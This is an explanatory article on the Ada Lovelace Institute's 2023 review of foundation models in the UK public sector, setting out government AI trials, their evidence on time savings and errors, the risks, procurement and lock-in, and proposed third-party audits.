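# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review of foundation models in the UK public sector

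## The review, its evidence and the uses it found

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* is an evidence review for British officials deciding whether and how to use AI systems such as ChatGPT. The institute is an independent research body and registered charity in London whose stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. Elliot Jones wrote the review with contributions from four colleagues. It came out in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

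The institute took up the subject because of what happened in those eleven months. ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, and companies were pitching similar tools to government. Public bodies faced growing demand while their budgets shrank in real terms. Many also had old IT systems and data scattered across departments, so software that could read and summarise large amounts of text appealed to them. Jones advises defining the problem first and only then asking whether this technology suits it. The review is mainly for policymakers and public-sector leaders, but Jones also identifies the parts relevant to product teams, regulators, civil society groups and companies that sell to the state.

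### Terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at large scale that other people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a report or answer a question from the public, whereas a narrow AI system does only the job it was trained for. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that learns from text and produces text in reply to an instruction. GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, is an example.

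Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task or setting. In one of Jones's case studies, a public body fine-tunes an LLM on past correspondence and case notes, then uses it to create fictional service users so that staff can look for privacy and security risks before sending any real letters. An application programming interface (API) lets one organisation's software send data to another's model and receive the output. Sending data out matters a good deal for a public body because, if a council builds a chatbot on a company's API, whatever residents type into it goes to the company.

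The institute first used the term "general-purpose AI", from the draft EU AI Act, but switched after finding that people used the vocabulary differently. It chose "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University had coined and the UK government had adopted. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, still uses the term and defines it in much the same way. It treats LLMs as the kind of foundation model that handles text.

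### How the institute gathered its evidence

Jones set out to answer five questions:

1. What is a foundation model, and what do the overlapping terms around it mean?
2. How is government using these models, formally and informally, and what else does it have in development?
3. Which problems in public services do local and central government expect the models to solve, and do better, sturdier or better regulated tools already exist?
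4. What risks, unintended consequences and limits do the models bring, including for government's own autonomy?
5. How should government control its use of them, and where does it need hard rules as opposed to guidance?

The institute's staff read academic literature, news reports and transparency documents for the review. They held two expert roundtables, one with government product teams and one with industry and civil society. They also commissioned the AI Law Consultancy, a practice run by two barristers, to search UK legislation, regulation and guidance for mentions of foundation models and related terms. The search ran from 27 June to 19 July 2023. The review also draws on other organisations' events, including a meeting on generative AI in local government at the London Office of Technology and Innovation.

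Jones acknowledges the roundtables' weaknesses. Officials know more about government's plans but may not go beyond agreed positions. Outside experts can speak more freely, but they bring preconceptions about whether foundation models belong in government.

The acknowledgements name 18 outside contributors to the roundtables, interviews and informal conversations. Five work for suppliers: Palantir, Faculty, Accenture, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Mantis NLP, a small firm that had built prototype chat interfaces for the GOV.UK website. Most of the others come from departments and public agencies, universities and research institutes, and local-government technology bodies. None comes from a trade union, an advice service such as Citizens Advice or a charity for people who depend on public services, though others may have taken part unnamed. The gap is awkward because Jones criticises the government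 for leaving such groups out of its first announcements about the Frontier AI Taskforce, the state's new AI unit.

The review is good evidence of what well-placed people believed and had read by the middle of 2023, but not of how well any system works, because the institute ran no trial and measured no tool's accuracy, speed or cost. Its methods section describes the closing recommendations as "provisional". In a shorter policy briefing from the same month, also titled *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), the institute more bluntly judged the claimed benefits "unproven" and speculative. These included more efficient services, more personal government communication and easier access to internal knowledge.

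### What staff were already using

Leaders in local authorities reported that many employees already used ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in their work. One leader was surprised to learn this at a staff away day. By February 2023, central government departments were reportedly asking the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) whether civil servants could use ChatGPT to help write briefings. DSIT urged caution but did not rule it out.

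David Eaves, an associate professor in digital government at University College London, likened this to a "Dropbox moment". Employees had begun sharing files through Dropbox and looking things up on Wikipedia before IT departments introduced or monitored those services. Chatbots were spreading in the same way, but much faster, because they were free, took instructions in ordinary language and were widely covered in the news. A public body cannot control their use through purchasing rules alone, because staff can open them in a browser without buying anything.

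The evidence for all this is plausible but thin. The account of the councils rests on a single roundtable in London on 8 June 2023, and the account of Whitehall rests on a press report. Neither includes a count of users.

Authorised use had barely begun. Participants in the institute's roundtables knew of demos, prototypes and proofs of concept, but of no live system available to large numbers of civil servants or members of the public.

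The government's first response therefore dealt with the free public tools. On 29 June 2023 the Central Digital and Data Office, a unit at the centre of government, issued guidance to civil servants on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It let them use public chatbots, provided that they checked the output for bias and falsehood and cited it properly. What it restricted was the input. Civil servants were never to enter:

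- sensitive or classified information
- anything that would reveal the government's intentions early
- personal data.

This led to two specific bans. Civil servants could not have a chatbot write a paper on a change of policy, because they would first have to enter the unannounced policy into it. They also could not have a chatbot analyse a dataset for a government paper unless the data was already public or its owner had consented. The office planned to review the guidance after six months, and Jones points out that not all of it would apply to an LLM product on the government's own servers.

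### What officials hoped to do

Jones groups the main hopes under four headings, and an appendix to the review lists possible applications. One from each group:

- Document analysis: picking out the key information in a legal contract, to shorten the time that review takes.
- Decision support: summarising incoming cases and suggesting a category for each, so that they reach the right specialist.
- Public enquiries: helping call-centre staff find the information that a caller needs.
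- Knowledge management: searching a "Corporate Memory Bank" for earlier work on a similar question, so that the organisation does not forget what it once knew.

Uses under the same heading can differ greatly in what is at stake. "Decision support" covers both sorting casework, where a specialist can quickly spot a mistake, and evaluating people's eligibility for welfare. The appendix also lists CV screening, interpreting old computer code and an "adversarial" tool that looks for flaws and counterarguments in a draft policy paper.

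Roundtable participants were particularly interested in knowledge management inside government, but some cautioned that government data was often poor and that a model working from it would produce poor answers. Several of the uses would have broken the June 2023 guidance if tried on a public chatbot, because casework contains personal data and draft policy reveals government's intentions. These uses need a system that government hosts itself or controls by contract.

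The institute sent participants worked examples beforehand as "thinking prompts", based on real or proposed applications with the details changed. These examples already included summarising reports, translating documents, analysing large datasets and answering public enquiries, the tasks that Jones then reports as typical of participants' proposals. The overlap makes the list weaker evidence of what officials would have asked for unprompted, though it may only mean that the institute had chosen its examples well.

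### How far use had spread by 2026

The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in the same autumn. It reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that 37% of the bodies that responded had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. Horton (2024), in *AI not widely used in government*, reported that 87 bodies responded, that those using AI typically had one or two uses each, and that 70% were piloting or planning AI. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including older narrow systems, so they set an upper limit on the use of foundation models at the time.

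An equivalent total for 2026 is hard to find. Murray (2026) conceded in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that no single mandatory reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. In a July 2026 letter about digital and AI skills, Emran Mian, the senior official at DSIT, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the government had no clear forecasts of AI demand and would publish data from its new digital performance framework once departments reported consistently enough (Mian, 2026). The available figures are for individual tools, and most come from the organisations that run those tools and have reason to promote them.

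Even so, use is clearly growing. The largest numbers are for general office assistants. Ministers told the UK Parliament in *AI in Government* (2025) that 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations had tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant inside Microsoft's office software, between September and December 2024. By April 2026 the tax authority, HMRC, was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences on its own, as Horton reported in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026). A licence doesn't show regular use, and the civil service's staff survey of autumn 2025 is a better guide. In that survey, 27% of respondents credited AI with saving them at least an hour a week, according to Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026). The share who used AI was presumably higher, since the figure excludes users who saved less time.

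Assist, a drafting and planning tool for government communications staff, shows how quickly the review's finding about live systems went out of date. Its developers launched a prototype in November 2023, a month after the review appeared, and took it live in April 2025, according to the OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026). Government Communications says in *Supporting communicators with generative AI* that Assist was the first cross-government generative AI tool to reach "live" status, which requires an independent assessment of security, accessibility and service standards.

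The user figures for Assist may not be comparable. Government Communications' *Accelerating content creation for government communicators* reports over 4,500 users in May 2025, or more than 70% of all potential users, which implies a pool of roughly 6,400 people. Five months later, the Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) put the number of users at 6,500. Either almost the whole profession had started using the tool by then, or the later figure counts everyone with access. The second explanation seems more likely, because only about 30% of users logged in during a given week in May.

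Humphrey is a suite of tools from the Incubator for AI, a team of government technologists. As Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* described the original package, it included Consult for sorting responses to public consultations, Parlex for searching parliamentary debates, Minute for transcribing meetings, Redbox for summaries and briefings, and Lex for legal analysis. Progress has been uneven. According to the government's own progress page, *Innovation and prototyping*:

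- Consult has handled 38 live consultations across 10 departments, but will reach all central departments only from 2027, subject to further testing.
- Minute went through a trial with 400 users in 22 local authorities in July 2025.
- Parlex was among the tools in five pilots in November 2025.
- Extract, a later tool that digitises planning documents, has been open to every local authority in England since May 2026.

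Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that probation staff used the Ministry of Justice's transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, to summarise more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026.

Most of these tools serve staff, but GOV.UK Chat serves the public, which makes it the closest to the round-the-clock enquiry chatbot in Jones's appendix. It answers questions in plain language, using only official GOV.UK content, and runs on Anthropic's LLM, Claude. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in its two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The service opened Chat inside the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By the launch, over 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions,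 according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The app had 563,000 registered users in the week after the launch, according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Only about 1.4% of them had tried Chat, though few can have known it was there. In July the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) reported more than 600,000 downloads of the app but gave no figure for Chat more precise than "thousands" of users. By then the same team was exploring agentic AI to help users complete tasks as well as find information. In August 2026 its guidance page, *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), still described Chat as "experimental".

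## Deciding whether to use a foundation model

The Ada Lovelace Institute advises officials to define the problem before choosing a technology. If callers to a council wait too long for an answer about housing benefit, for example, starting there keeps officials from rushing into whatever technology is new at the time.

They should then compare the proposed use with its counterfactuals, meaning what the body would do instead. For the benefit callers, that might be more call-centre staff, a better search page or a clearer letter. Jones asks whether these more mature options would work better or cost less, and accepts that officials may need a demonstration or a pilot to find out. This step is easy to skip because a pilot usually compares a new tool with current practice, and almost any tool will look good if current practice is bad enough.

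Jones proposes making the comparison against the Nolan principles, the seven standards for UK public office: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. Government already accepts them, so nobody has to invent a new code for AI. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, argued that AI poses a particular challenge to openness, accountability and objectivity.

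Jones doesn't turn the principles into a scoring method, so officials must work out what each one requires. Accountability might mean that a claimant who receives wrong advice can find out who is responsible and get it corrected. That is fairly simple when a named adviser gave the advice, but a chatbot's error could come from the supplier's model, the department's instructions to it or an outdated web page. Human advisers can also be biased or mistaken, and the same test applies to them.

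### Novelty and efficiency

Government participants in the institute's roundtables compared the excitement about foundation models to the earlier hype about blockchain. Industry representatives, who sell the models, said that public-sector clients saw them as a "magic" solution and feared missing out. Jones adds that senior leaders often change priorities, so departments drop some successful pilots and continue some failed ones until they become routine and expensive.

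Participants also worried that government talked about AI mostly in terms of efficiency. Jones gives the example of a welfare department, which could use a model to run its existing system faster and so intensify practices that are already punitive. It could instead use AI to find people who are entitled to a benefit but don't receive it. Either project might save staff time, so the department can't choose between them by measuring time saved. Jones adds in a footnote that some people who don't claim may not want a bureaucracy they consider hostile to come looking for them.

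### Risks and their setting

For the risks, Jones borrows six categories from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger and colleagues drew them up in *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), and Jones extends them to foundation models generally. Each has at least one public-sector example in the review:

- Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion: a model works less well in less widely spoken languages, so refugees and asylum seekers get a poorer service.
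- Information hazards: a model that screens job applications infers a candidate's religion from the clubs they belong to.
- Misinformation harms: a chatbot gives wrong advice, and someone fails to claim a benefit they are owed.
- Malicious uses: a campaign floods a public consultation with machine-written responses.
- Human–computer interaction harms: someone confides in a friendly chatbot about family problems, and the public body passes the details to immigration services.
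- Automation, access and environmental harms: a service moves to an AI tool that people without internet access can't use.

The human–computer category also includes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output even when it is wrong.

How much these risks matter depends on the setting. Jones contrasts a tool that helps civil servants search confidential internal documents with a chatbot that tells the public about benefits. The search tool could leak sensitive data or repeat biases, but staff can correct for much of that through training, guidance and supervision. A member of the public who gets a wrong answer from the chatbot may go without benefits.

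The boundary is less clear in Jones's discussion of pilots. Roundtable participants wanted government to begin with small, low-risk trials, and one suggestion is a chatbot that helps the public find published policies. This seems safe if the chatbot only returns documents, but if it also summarises the rules on benefits, it is close to the risky chatbot described earlier.

The review also suggests starting with summarising and sorting casework, with a specialist checking the results. Larger pilots could follow for riskier uses, such as automatically generated emails to residents, with officials sending different versions to different groups and comparing the results (A/B testing). The review's conclusion includes starting small among its priorities, but these particular pilots are only suggestions.

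Jones is stricter about systems that turn a written instruction into an action on a screen or in the physical world. These need a full risk assessment before government even pilots them, as well as rigorous testing and a clear account of who is legally responsible and how people can seek redress. An official can stop a wrong letter that a model has drafted, but loses that chance if the model sends the letter or changes a benefit claim itself. The Government Digital Service has already done exploratory work on agentic AI for GOV.UK, which under Jones's condition would need a full risk assessment before any pilot.

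### What the Copilot trials measured

The best-known British figure for time saved by a foundation model is 26 minutes a day. It comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 20,000 civil servants used Copilot in late 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey in which they chose a range for the time they saved per day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each range and 60 minutes for the top one.

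The 26-minute figure is an average of guesses by just over a third of the participants, with no comparison group. Those who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. Of the respondents, 17% noticed no clear saving, but 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without the tool.

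The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined its 1,000 licences more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on 300 diaries in which staff logged each task they did with Copilot during a week in November 2024, how long it took, and how long they estimated it would have taken without Copilot. Analysts counted the time as lost if the user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was there.

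With that adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results. Times are in minutes and seconds, and accuracy is out of 5.

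| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually slow or skilled participant could explain any of these gaps. The Excel result is still a reason to distrust the diaries, because staff had reported saving time on data analysis, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate at it.

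The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that. Some users said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. Among respondents, 22% had noticed false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% had not. The rest were unsure, hadn't used the tool or didn't answer.

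### A worked example: summarising 1,000 cases

Summarising casework is one of the low-risk pilots in the review, but the Home Office tried it on asylum claims, where a mistake can contribute to sending someone back to danger. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers an LLM tool that summarises interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. Decision-makers in two units tested it over two eight-week periods in 2024. They logged 334 cases with the tool available, and a comparison group logged 95 without it.

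The group with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. But technical specialists had checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it, and had withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went through the usual process.

Applied to 1,000 cases, these figures give:

- Faulty summaries: 9% of 1,000, or 90.
- Hours saved: 910 usable summaries at 23 minutes each, or about 349 hours. (Crediting all 1,000 cases with the saving would give 383.)
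- Break-even checking time: 349 hours spread over 1,000 summaries, or about 21 minutes each.

If checking takes longer than 21 minutes per case, it takes more time than the tool saves. The Home Office doesn't say how long its specialists took, and the 23-minute figure excludes their work. Its percentages imply that reviewing a transcript without the tool takes about 72 minutes, so checking the whole transcript properly would take more than three times as long as the tool saves. A ten-minute check would preserve about 182 hours of the saving, but if it caught 90% of the faulty summaries, nine would still reach decision-makers.

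The tool dates from 2024, and a newer model may well make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes would barely change the break-even point, which is 23 minutes even for a model that makes none. They could change how thorough a check the department needs, but the department would have to measure the new error rate to know.

The Home Office also found that quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a faulty summary reaches a decision-maker, because the specialists had already removed the ones they found. Even with those removed, 23% of users weren't fully confident in the information in the summaries, though that figure seems to come from 26 survey responses, which would mean six people. Some users said they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each point came from.

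The pilot is an incomplete test of counterfactuals because it compared the tool with ordinary practice and not with a simpler fix, such as asking interviewers to write a short structured summary at the end. Other units in the department tried an AI search assistant for its country policy documents. Its users saved an average of 37 minutes per case but still had to open the full document before relying on it. The two savings aren't directly comparable, but the search assistant is closer to the internal search that Jones considers less risky, and it gives users a source to check.

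A minister said in spring 2026 that the summarising tool was not yet in operational use (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*). In June 2026 the information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the Home Office could withhold additional material requested on its evaluation, so outsiders can't examine the pilots much further for now.

Three barristers have also argued that the department's use of the two tools may breach duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, commissioned their opinion, and EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported it. No court has ruled on the argument.

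### Errors that a reader may miss

The Home Office's specialists looked for inaccurate or missing information in individual summaries, but bias can be much harder to see. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, took real notes on 617 older people from a London council's records and made a matching version of each with the gender changed. Rickman then had four models summarise both versions at several lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

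Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries about men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "complex" 167 times in summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, and "unable" 373 times against 276. In one pair of summaries based on otherwise identical notes, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

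The problem was mostly omission. Rickman checked for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities. A social worker might therefore find nothing false in one of Gemma's summaries, and would need to see the paired version to notice what was missing. The study was limited to short notes from one council and small models from 2024, and it didn't measure whether anyone received less care. But two models of similar size and age behaved quite differently on the same records, so a council can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

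In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, a panel that advises on public events, recommended that Aston Villa give no tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters for a match in November. West Midlands Police's written report to the group cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief inspector of constabulary investigated, and *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a Copilot search. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable had told MPs that the force hadn't used AI, but later admitted in a letter that it had.

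Computing's headline puts the error "behind" the ban, which doesn't fit Cooke's timeline. The group decided on 16 October, and the invented match appeared in a report for a further meeting on 24 October. The error still mattered because the group's chair intended to rely on that report for a completely fresh look at the issue.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and doesn't attribute any of them to AI. Cooke also concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's case against the visiting fans, and that some of the material bypassed its intelligence unit. Copilot supplied a false claim to people who were already overstating their evidence, and nobody caught it. In August 2026 the police complaints watchdog said it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable and four others over the ban (IOPC, 2026). The investigation is not a finding against them.

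### The dispute over productivity and speed

In May 2026 the institute returned to the subject in a briefing, *Measuring up*, which Markson (2026) summarised in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. The institute says most studies count time or money saved and ignore whether services improve. Many savings estimates also leave out the lifetime cost of the technology, or what else the money could have bought. The institute criticises industry influence on research, selective use of good results and a shortage of studies that follow a tool over time. It asks researchers to report ranges instead of single figures, and to say where AI hinders work as well as where it helps.

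The criticism clearly applies to the 26-minute figure but fits the other trials less well. The Department for Business and Trade reported which tasks took longer with Copilot, and the Home Office said its pilots were too small to establish value for money. Neither department has shown, or claimed to have shown, that its tool is worth the cost.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also has drawbacks. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, has made similar arguments, as has the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. The plan urges the public sector to "scan, pilot, scale". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* divides the usual case for AI into claims about efficiency and claims about quality, and grants that both sound plausible in theory.

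The argument about delay is serious, and the counterfactual test should include it. By the Home Office's figures, handling 1,000 cases without the tool takes up to 349 more hours of staff time, and asylum seekers may wait longer for an answer. Slow or mistaken decisions already harm people, though no AI trial records that harm. But the argument can't establish that a particular tool works. The action plan itself puts piloting before scaling, so it and Jones disagree mostly about how much evidence a pilot must produce before a department expands it. David Eaves, who contributed to the 2023 review, took a position in between. He said government should be a "fast follower" that adopts established technology promptly and leaves the newest to others.

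Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, and author of *Resisting AI* (2022), doubts the whole enterprise, arguing that these models cannot repair services that are failing because they lack funding. His argument is most convincing where the shortage is of something like housing, which faster paperwork cannot create, and weaker where paperwork keeps staff away from the people they are meant to help. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, cites a council that claims AI has saved its adult social care workers 44% of their administrative time and let it start reducing a backlog of need. If the claim holds up, it is a counterexample to McQuillan's argument. So far it is only the council's own claim, and it concerns the same kind of service in which Rickman found one model playing down women's needs.

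## Buying a system and having it audited

A public body that decides to use a foundation model must then choose how to get one. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes four routes:

- Built in-house: the body trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes an open-source one on government data.
- Built for the customer: a supplier fine-tunes a model for the body, for example to search its internal documents.
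- Reached through an API: the body's own service connects to a company's model.
- Embedded in everyday software: the model comes inside a product such as Google Docs, PowerPoint or ChatGPT.

Jones doesn't compare the routes point by point, but the main differences follow from how each one works.

| Route | Who holds the data | Who can inspect the model | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
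| In-house | The public body, on its own or rented servers | The body, though it may not know what an open-source model learned from | Fairly easy, but the body depends on a few specialists |
| Built for the customer | The body, the supplier or both, depending on the contract | The supplier, and the body if the contract allows it | Hard if the supplier owns the fine-tuned model |
| API | The company receives whatever the service sends | Only the company, though the body can test the answers | Connecting to a rival may be quick, but the body must test the service again |
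| Embedded | Usually the software company | Only the software company or its model supplier | As hard as leaving the software itself |

Copilot takes the embedded route, so the AI with the most users in central government is also among the hardest for departments to inspect.

Security also depends largely on who hosts the system. A department that buys an off-the-shelf product relies on the supplier's defences, and Jones warns that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. A department that hosts a model itself has more control but must pay for the staff and equipment. Wherever the model is hosted, if it has access to internal files, it could show people documents they have no permission to read.

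Industry and civil society participants in the institute's roundtables disagreed about how much government should buy rather than build. Buying gives faster access to the newest models, but officials may never learn enough to judge what they have bought. Companies also design products for a wide range of clients, most of whom don't have to justify decisions about welfare or healthcare to the people affected.

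### Terms to settle before signing

Jones argues that government is a large enough customer to make suppliers meet public standards. Officials should write ethical requirements into the tender and the contract from the start. The developer usually has to fix problems such as bias while training the model, so a buyer can do little about them except through the terms it sets.

The review suggests that a body buying a summarising tool ask how the supplier dealt with gender and racial bias when it chose training data and fine-tuned the model. Rickman's care-notes study is a good reason to also ask for test results on similar records, since a general assurance would not have revealed the difference between Gemma and Llama 3. For a public chatbot, the review suggests asking where people's questions go and how well the company protects them.

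Government participants also raised the problem of technical lock-in, where dependence on one supplier's technology makes switching slow or expensive. Jones gives the example of a department that buys a model tied to one provider's data formats and cloud hosting. To switch providers after a few years, the department would have to convert its files, move them to another cloud, repeat any fine-tuning on a different model and test the result.

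Suppose switching providers would cost £2 million and the department expects to need the system for four more years. The current provider could then charge up to £500,000 a year more than a rival before switching saved any money. These figures are invented, but a provider can make a reasonable estimate of the real ones.

Jones recommends interoperable standards, which are formats and connections that other suppliers' products can use. These would make the files cheaper to convert and move, but would reduce the cost of testing less, because a new model may handle the same records differently. The department therefore needs to establish the cost of leaving a supplier while rivals are still bidding.

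### Who has the bargaining power

The argument from buying power is much weaker for councils. For *Spending wisely*, the institute's later study of local government in England, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed people involved in buying AI and held a workshop with them. Some councils were buying AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and keep up. Their staff often lacked the time or knowledge to test suppliers' claims, and a few large suppliers held most of the power in the market. The study is small and covers all kinds of AI, but it is better evidence about councils than the review's general statement about government.

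The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024) examines 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and reports that councils still lacked adequate support. Machirori and Studman add that these documents used more than 50 terms for ideas about social benefit and gave no standard way to weigh social benefit against value for money. They call for a national taskforce, lasting at least three years, to write contract templates and train buyers. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* draws on their work and offers councils questions about equality and data protection. It also responds to councils' need for contract clauses that let them track a product's actual effects.

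The Procurement Act 2023 applies to purchases that began on or after 24 February 2025, according to *PPN 017*, the UK government's policy note on transparency about AI in procurement. The Act is meant to make public purchasing simpler and more open, but Machirori and Studman point out that it doesn't deal specifically with buying AI. The policy note applies to central departments and their associated bodies, and invites other authorities to follow it.

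Much of the official advice is older than ChatGPT. The Office for AI published its *Guidelines for AI procurement* on 8 June 2020, according to Nash and Mo's *The reality of buying AI*. The review's legal survey listed the Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing body, as having said nothing about foundation models. The service now has its own *AI Buyers Guidance*, which still includes the Office for AI's guidelines among its key publications. The service became the Government Commercial Agency in April 2026.

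According to the Financial Times' *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (2025), central government has also used its buying power to attract investment in British AI infrastructure and talent. It signed several "strategic partnerships" with American companies, under which it would adopt their technology in the public sector in exchange for investment. A government that has promised to adopt a company's products cannot as easily threaten to walk away over audit rights or exit terms.

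### A state-owned model

Some roundtable participants wanted government to train or fine-tune its own models. Think tanks and academics of different political leanings had already proposed a state-owned LLM, often called "BritGPT". Supporters said the state could make such a model safe and tailor it to public services, and many envisaged working with private companies. In many of the proposals, the estimated cost was between £200 million and £1 billion over a couple of years.

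The institute thought that a copy of GPT-4, or a rival to it, was unlikely to bring enough public benefit to justify the cost. The review's account of the market helps explain why. Training a leading model is very expensive but running it is comparatively cheap, which favours companies that can spread the training cost over many customers. The computing power used to train leading models also grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a government that matched GPT-4 would have had to keep spending to stop its model from falling behind.

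Jones saw more value in public support for useful AI that the market neglects. A participant at another organisation's roundtable similarly thought government should concentrate on designing services around their users. Government could pursue either idea without building a British GPT-4, perhaps by fine-tuning an existing open-source model.

The case for state ownership has become stronger since then, because foreign companies may not always be able to supply their models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce began requiring Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. GOV.UK Chat also runs on an Anthropic model, and a similar order covering that model could take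 the service offline.

A week later, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies", as the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports. The warning still doesn't show that BritGPT would be worth its price. Surrey's researchers recommend agreements on access between governments and investment that a mid-sized country can afford. A department could also protect itself by keeping a backup, either a second supplier's model or an open-source one on its own servers, if the weaker backup is good enough for the job.

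In August 2026 the government chose a smaller project. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the first four contests in a scheme that pays British start-ups to develop prototypes further:

- AI for automating NHS work and coordinating care
- more efficient use of computing power
- secure connections between defence data and AI
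- tests of the security of AI agents.

The scheme may give departments more British suppliers to choose from, but a department could still become locked in to one of them. Winning companies keep the intellectual property they create, which gives them a reason to take part and a product to sell elsewhere. But it also means a department could help pay for a system that only one company can later supply. Departments could reduce this risk by securing the right to export their data and keep using what they paid for.

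### Keeping data in Britain

Officials at the roundtables said they needed data centres in the UK for sensitive and classified work. Jones adds that foreign cloud services expose government to price rises, damaged undersea cables and a loss of control over confidential data. The review suggests that, for some uses, government "could seek to ensure" that cloud companies put more data centres in the UK.

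The Ada Lovelace Institute's policy briefing goes further and lists "requiring that data used for foundation model applications is held locally". The explanation beneath it is narrower and concerns sensitive data that the law doesn't allow to leave the country. The narrower version makes more sense, because the quoted wording would also cover a chatbot that uses only published web pages, and holding public information abroad does little harm.

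Keeping servers in Britain also solves only part of the problem. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, told Parliament in July 2026 that foreign companies own and run most of the large-scale computing in the UK. If those companies or their governments cut off access, the servers could become unusable even if they were in Britain. Local storage helps a department comply with rules on data transfers and avoid disruption from some cable failures. To keep a service running through a dispute, the department also needs control of the software that operates the servers.

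### How the proposed audits would work

In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the maker and the user of an AI system examines the system. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three linked kinds of audit, and Jones welcomes the approach.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. Auditors check how it manages risk and who is responsible for what, and they compile a record of how it designed, trained and tested the model. They need access to internal documents, training data and staff.

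In a model audit, auditors test the model after its initial training but before anyone builds it into a product. At a minimum, they measure how well it performs various tasks, how it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data and how truthful its outputs are.

An application audit covers the finished product. Auditors check that its intended use is legal, then track its effects on users, other groups and the environment. The audit has to continue after launch because a single test can't reveal everything people will do with the product.

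The results of each audit can help with the others. If a model audit found lower accuracy in Welsh, auditors of a council's benefits chatbot would know to test its Welsh answers closely, and the mistakes they found could help the developer improve the model. Councils using the same model could share the first two audits, but each would need its own application audit because its chatbot would have different instructions and local information.

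Jones would apply the requirement to every foundation model system in government, including systems that public bodies build themselves and products that access a model through an API. An audit could stop a dangerous project before launch and help officials judge whether it meets the Nolan principles. Companies that wanted government contracts would have to pay for audits. This would create steady work for auditors and provide experience that Parliament could use as the basis for a wider law.

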